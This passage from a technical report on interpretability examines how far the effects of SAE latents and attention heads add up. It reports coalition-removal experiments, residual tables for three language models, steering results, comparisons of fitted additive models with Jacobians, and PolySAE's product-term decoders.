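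A researcher who already suspects a particular group can avoid the search. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removes the main heads, then measures how much more each remaining head matters. In GPT-2, removing the three main heads on the Mary and John task lowers the model's margin by only 0.28, while removing the backup heads as well lowers it by 1.30. The method needs about one run per candidate, but it finds only components that back up the group chosen at the start.

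### How additive are SAE latents?

Scores based on coalitions are fairly new for SAE latents. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests Shapley-based scores for single latents against the effects of removing or amplifying them, and reports no known earlier systematic comparison. The most thorough study of joint effects is by Ma and colleagues, who test how well the effects of individual latents predict the effect of removing many together.

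They used three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B) and six behaviours, such as subject–verb agreement and recalling facts. For each prompt, they selected the 16 most active latents at one token position in one layer. To remove a latent, they subtracted its contribution from the activation vector and left everything else unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Keeping all 16 latents (the full coalition) therefore reproduces the original model exactly. They then ran the remaining layers and recorded one number, usually the difference between the scores of a correct and an incorrect word.

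They sampled 384 of the 65,536 coalitions for each prompt, keeping each latent with probability one half. To 256 of these they fitted an additive model with 17 parameters, one coefficient per latent and a constant. They tested its predictions on the other 128 and divided the mean squared error by the variance of the responses, which gives the share of variance that the model leaves unexplained. For comparison, the best additive model leaves one third of the variance unexplained for the AND of two features, and all of it for XOR.

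With unlimited data, this share would consist entirely of interactions. The part due to pairs would be

Σ_{i<j} (Banzhaf score of i and j)² / (16 × variance),

and larger groups would account for the rest. A pair whose mixed difference is positive on some backgrounds and negative on others can therefore have a small pair term, with the difference appearing in the larger groups.

In the layers used for the main comparison, all well past the middle of the network, the additive model typically explained more than 90% of the variance. The median share it left unexplained ranged from 1.5% to 8.2%.

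Ma and colleagues also checked whether this depends on the SAE's choice of directions. They replaced the 16 contributions with 16 random mixtures that span the same space and have the same total. The table gives the median unexplained share for the SAE latents and then for the mixtures, on 100 prompts per combination:

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 4.1% / 8.3% | 2.3% / 5.8% | 5.9% / 16.6% |
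| Subject–verb agreement | 3.3% / 7.6% | 2.2% / 12.0% | 1.9% / 7.0% |
| Gendered pronouns | 3.9% / 8.1% | 2.4% / 14.1% | 10.9% / 14.9% |
| Recalling facts | 5.6% / 9.4% | 5.5% / 13.3% | 8.0% / 13.8% |
| Mary and John | 2.1% / 2.4% | 1.6% / 3.8% | 4.9% / 7.9% |
| Comparing numbers | 2.2% / 3.2% | 6.5% / 6.6% | 6.3% / 17.8% |

The SAE latents had the lower share in all 18 combinations, though the difference was very small in two. Larger interventions can't explain the gap, because the vectors removed have the same mean and covariance in both cases.

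But the gap doesn't necessarily mean that SAE latents interact less in the sense of this report. Suppose the response is a² and one latent accounts for all of a = 2. The latent is either on or off, so the response is 4 or 0, and an additive model fits perfectly. If two mixtures each contribute 1 to a instead, removing both, either one or neither gives responses of 0, 1, 1 and 4, with a mixed difference of 2. Curvature along one direction now appears as an interaction between two mixtures. SAE latents may have low residuals partly because each one follows a direction in which the network curves, and the additive model has to fit only the two ends of that curve.

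The residuals also depend on depth. For copying in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share was 17.7% at layer 8 and 2.0% at layer 24. For comparing numbers in Llama, it was 32% at layer 8. The share decreased from the earliest to the latest layer in eight of nine comparisons, but rose from 20% to 26% for copying in Llama. The random mixtures showed the same decrease with depth, so some of it probably comes from having fewer layers left to run.

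### Ranking combinations, with and without pairs

Researchers often need only to know which combination of features has the largest effect, and for many purposes an additive model would be good enough. On the held-out coalitions, the rank correlation between the additive model's predictions and the true responses averaged 0.978. Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs raised the average to 0.996 and improved the correlation in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. Replacing the pair terms with 120 randomly chosen three-way terms worked less well in all 18, so the gain does not come only from having more coefficients. The coalition that the additive model ranked highest fell short of the true best by an average of 2.7% of the range of responses, compared with 0.5% when the model included pairs.

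Steering gave a very different result. Ma and colleagues took 16 published SAE directions that improve Llama-3.1 8B's answers and added them to the activations in different combinations. The response was accuracy on 1,400 difficult multiple-choice questions. They fitted the models to 512 combinations and tested them on another 512:

| Model | Rank correlation | Unexplained share of variance |
|---|---|---|
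| Additive | 0.587 | 64% |
| With pairs | 0.779 | 39% |

Several differences could explain why steering is less additive. The directions are added in 16 different layers, so later ones apply to activations that earlier ones have already changed. The model also did not produce these additions itself. Finally, accuracy counts threshold crossings, whereas a difference in word scores is continuous. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

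The benefit of pairs also varied by subject. In chemistry, the rank correlation rose from 0.317 to 0.713, but in law it fell from 0.506 to 0.416, and it fell slightly in three more of the 14 subjects. Each subject has only 100 questions, so a model with 137 coefficients may be fitting noise.

The unexplained share also depends on the size of the intervention. It decreased in eight of nine cases when Ma and colleagues halved each latent's contribution instead of removing it, and it usually increased when they used more latents. For number comparison in a smaller Gemma model, it rose from 4.6% with six latents to 8.7% with 20. One would expect this if many weak interactions add up.

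*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) recommends starting with an additive model, testing it on new interventions of the intended size, and adding pairwise terms only if they reduce the error. For a measure of how Qwen-2.5-7B refuses requests, the additive model explained 98.3% of the variance, and pairwise terms brought no detectable improvement. For GPT-2's heads on the Mary and John task, an interaction term was necessary. Of the three Erramilli tried, the most useful was between the heads that promote the right name and the heads that suppress it.

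### A fitted additive model is not a Jacobian

Additive models explain more than 90% of the variance in these results, but this does not show that first derivatives are good enough, because the models' coefficients are not first derivatives. Ma and colleagues fit the coefficients to hundreds of actual removals, and with enough data each would equal the latent's Banzhaf value, the average effect of removing it over all backgrounds. The Jacobian instead gives the effect of an infinitely small change on one background, the original input.

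The best additive model of a circuit can differ greatly from the linear approximation given by its Jacobian. For the AND circuit ReLU(2a + 2b − 3), the best additive model is a/2 + b/2 − 1/4, which leaves one third of the variance over the four coalitions unexplained. The Jacobian at (1, 1) is (2, 2). Extrapolating from that point gives 1, −1, −1 and −3 for the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), but the true values are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean squared error of this approximation is about 15 times the variance. For OR, the best additive model has coefficients of 1/2, but the slopes at (1, 1) are zero.

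Even an additive response can have misleading slopes. In the earlier example of ReLU(a − 1) + b, a and b don't interact, so the unexplained share is zero, but the Jacobian still overstates the effect of removing a. An additive model fitted to removals accounts for a threshold that affects only one feature.

In one experiment by Erramilli, predictions from gradients explained 81.8% of the variance in new responses to the larger interventions, while an additive model fitted to removals explained 96.9%. Multiplying all the gradients by a single fitted number raised their figure to 96.0%, so their relative sizes were nearly right and the error was mostly in the overall scale. This is encouraging for first-order methods, but fitting that number required real interventions, and rescaling cannot correct a zero slope like that of OR.

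The same comparison would take little compute for SAE latents. One backward pass per prompt gives the slope for each of the 16 latents, and multiplying the slopes by the latents' activations gives a prediction for every coalition. Scoring these predictions on the 128 held-out coalitions would show how much of the additive model's success the slopes can match. The comparison would still cover only effects on the model's output, not on the latents of a later layer.

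### Products in the decoder

PolySAE, which adds product terms to an SAE's decoder, also models interactions between latents, but in a different place. Koromilas and colleagues leave the encoder as it is, so each latent still corresponds to a direction in the activations. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as

constant + Az + λ₂ · B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃ · Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z),

where z is the list of latent activations, z ⊗ z lists all products of two latents, and z ⊗ z ⊗ z lists all products of three. Setting λ₂ and λ₃ to zero gives an ordinary SAE.

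Storing a separate vector for every pair would take too many parameters. PolySAE instead computes a small number of weighted sums of the latents, often 64, and squares and cubes them. If one of these sums is pa + qb, its square contains the term 2pq·ab. All pairs therefore share the same squares, and the extra terms add only 3% to the number of parameters for GPT-2 small.

In four language models, classifiers trained on PolySAE's latents scored about 8% higher on average than those trained on ordinary SAE latents, with similar reconstruction error. The learned pair weights were almost uncorrelated with how often the latents occur together (0.06), whereas the covariance of ordinary SAE latents had a correlation of 0.82. This suggests that the product terms do more than record common combinations.

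As in the "Starbucks" example, these terms describe what one activation vector contains, not what later layers do with it. Earlier layers may have combined "star" and "coffee" to create the extra component, but the decoder is trained only to reconstruct the vector accurately, regardless of how those layers computed it. Two latents with no product term can still feed an AND in the next MLP block, and a large product term can have no effect on later layers.

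The choice of decoder affects where an interaction seems to occur. If every later layer were linear, removing latents from an ordinary SAE would always give a mixed difference of zero, but removing them from a PolySAE could give a nonzero one, because removing "star" also removes its product with "coffee". Koromilas and colleagues found that adding an interaction direction to the activations steers the model's text towards the compound meaning. Later layers can therefore use such a direction when it is present, but the experiment doesn't show that they would combine "star" and "coffee" themselves.
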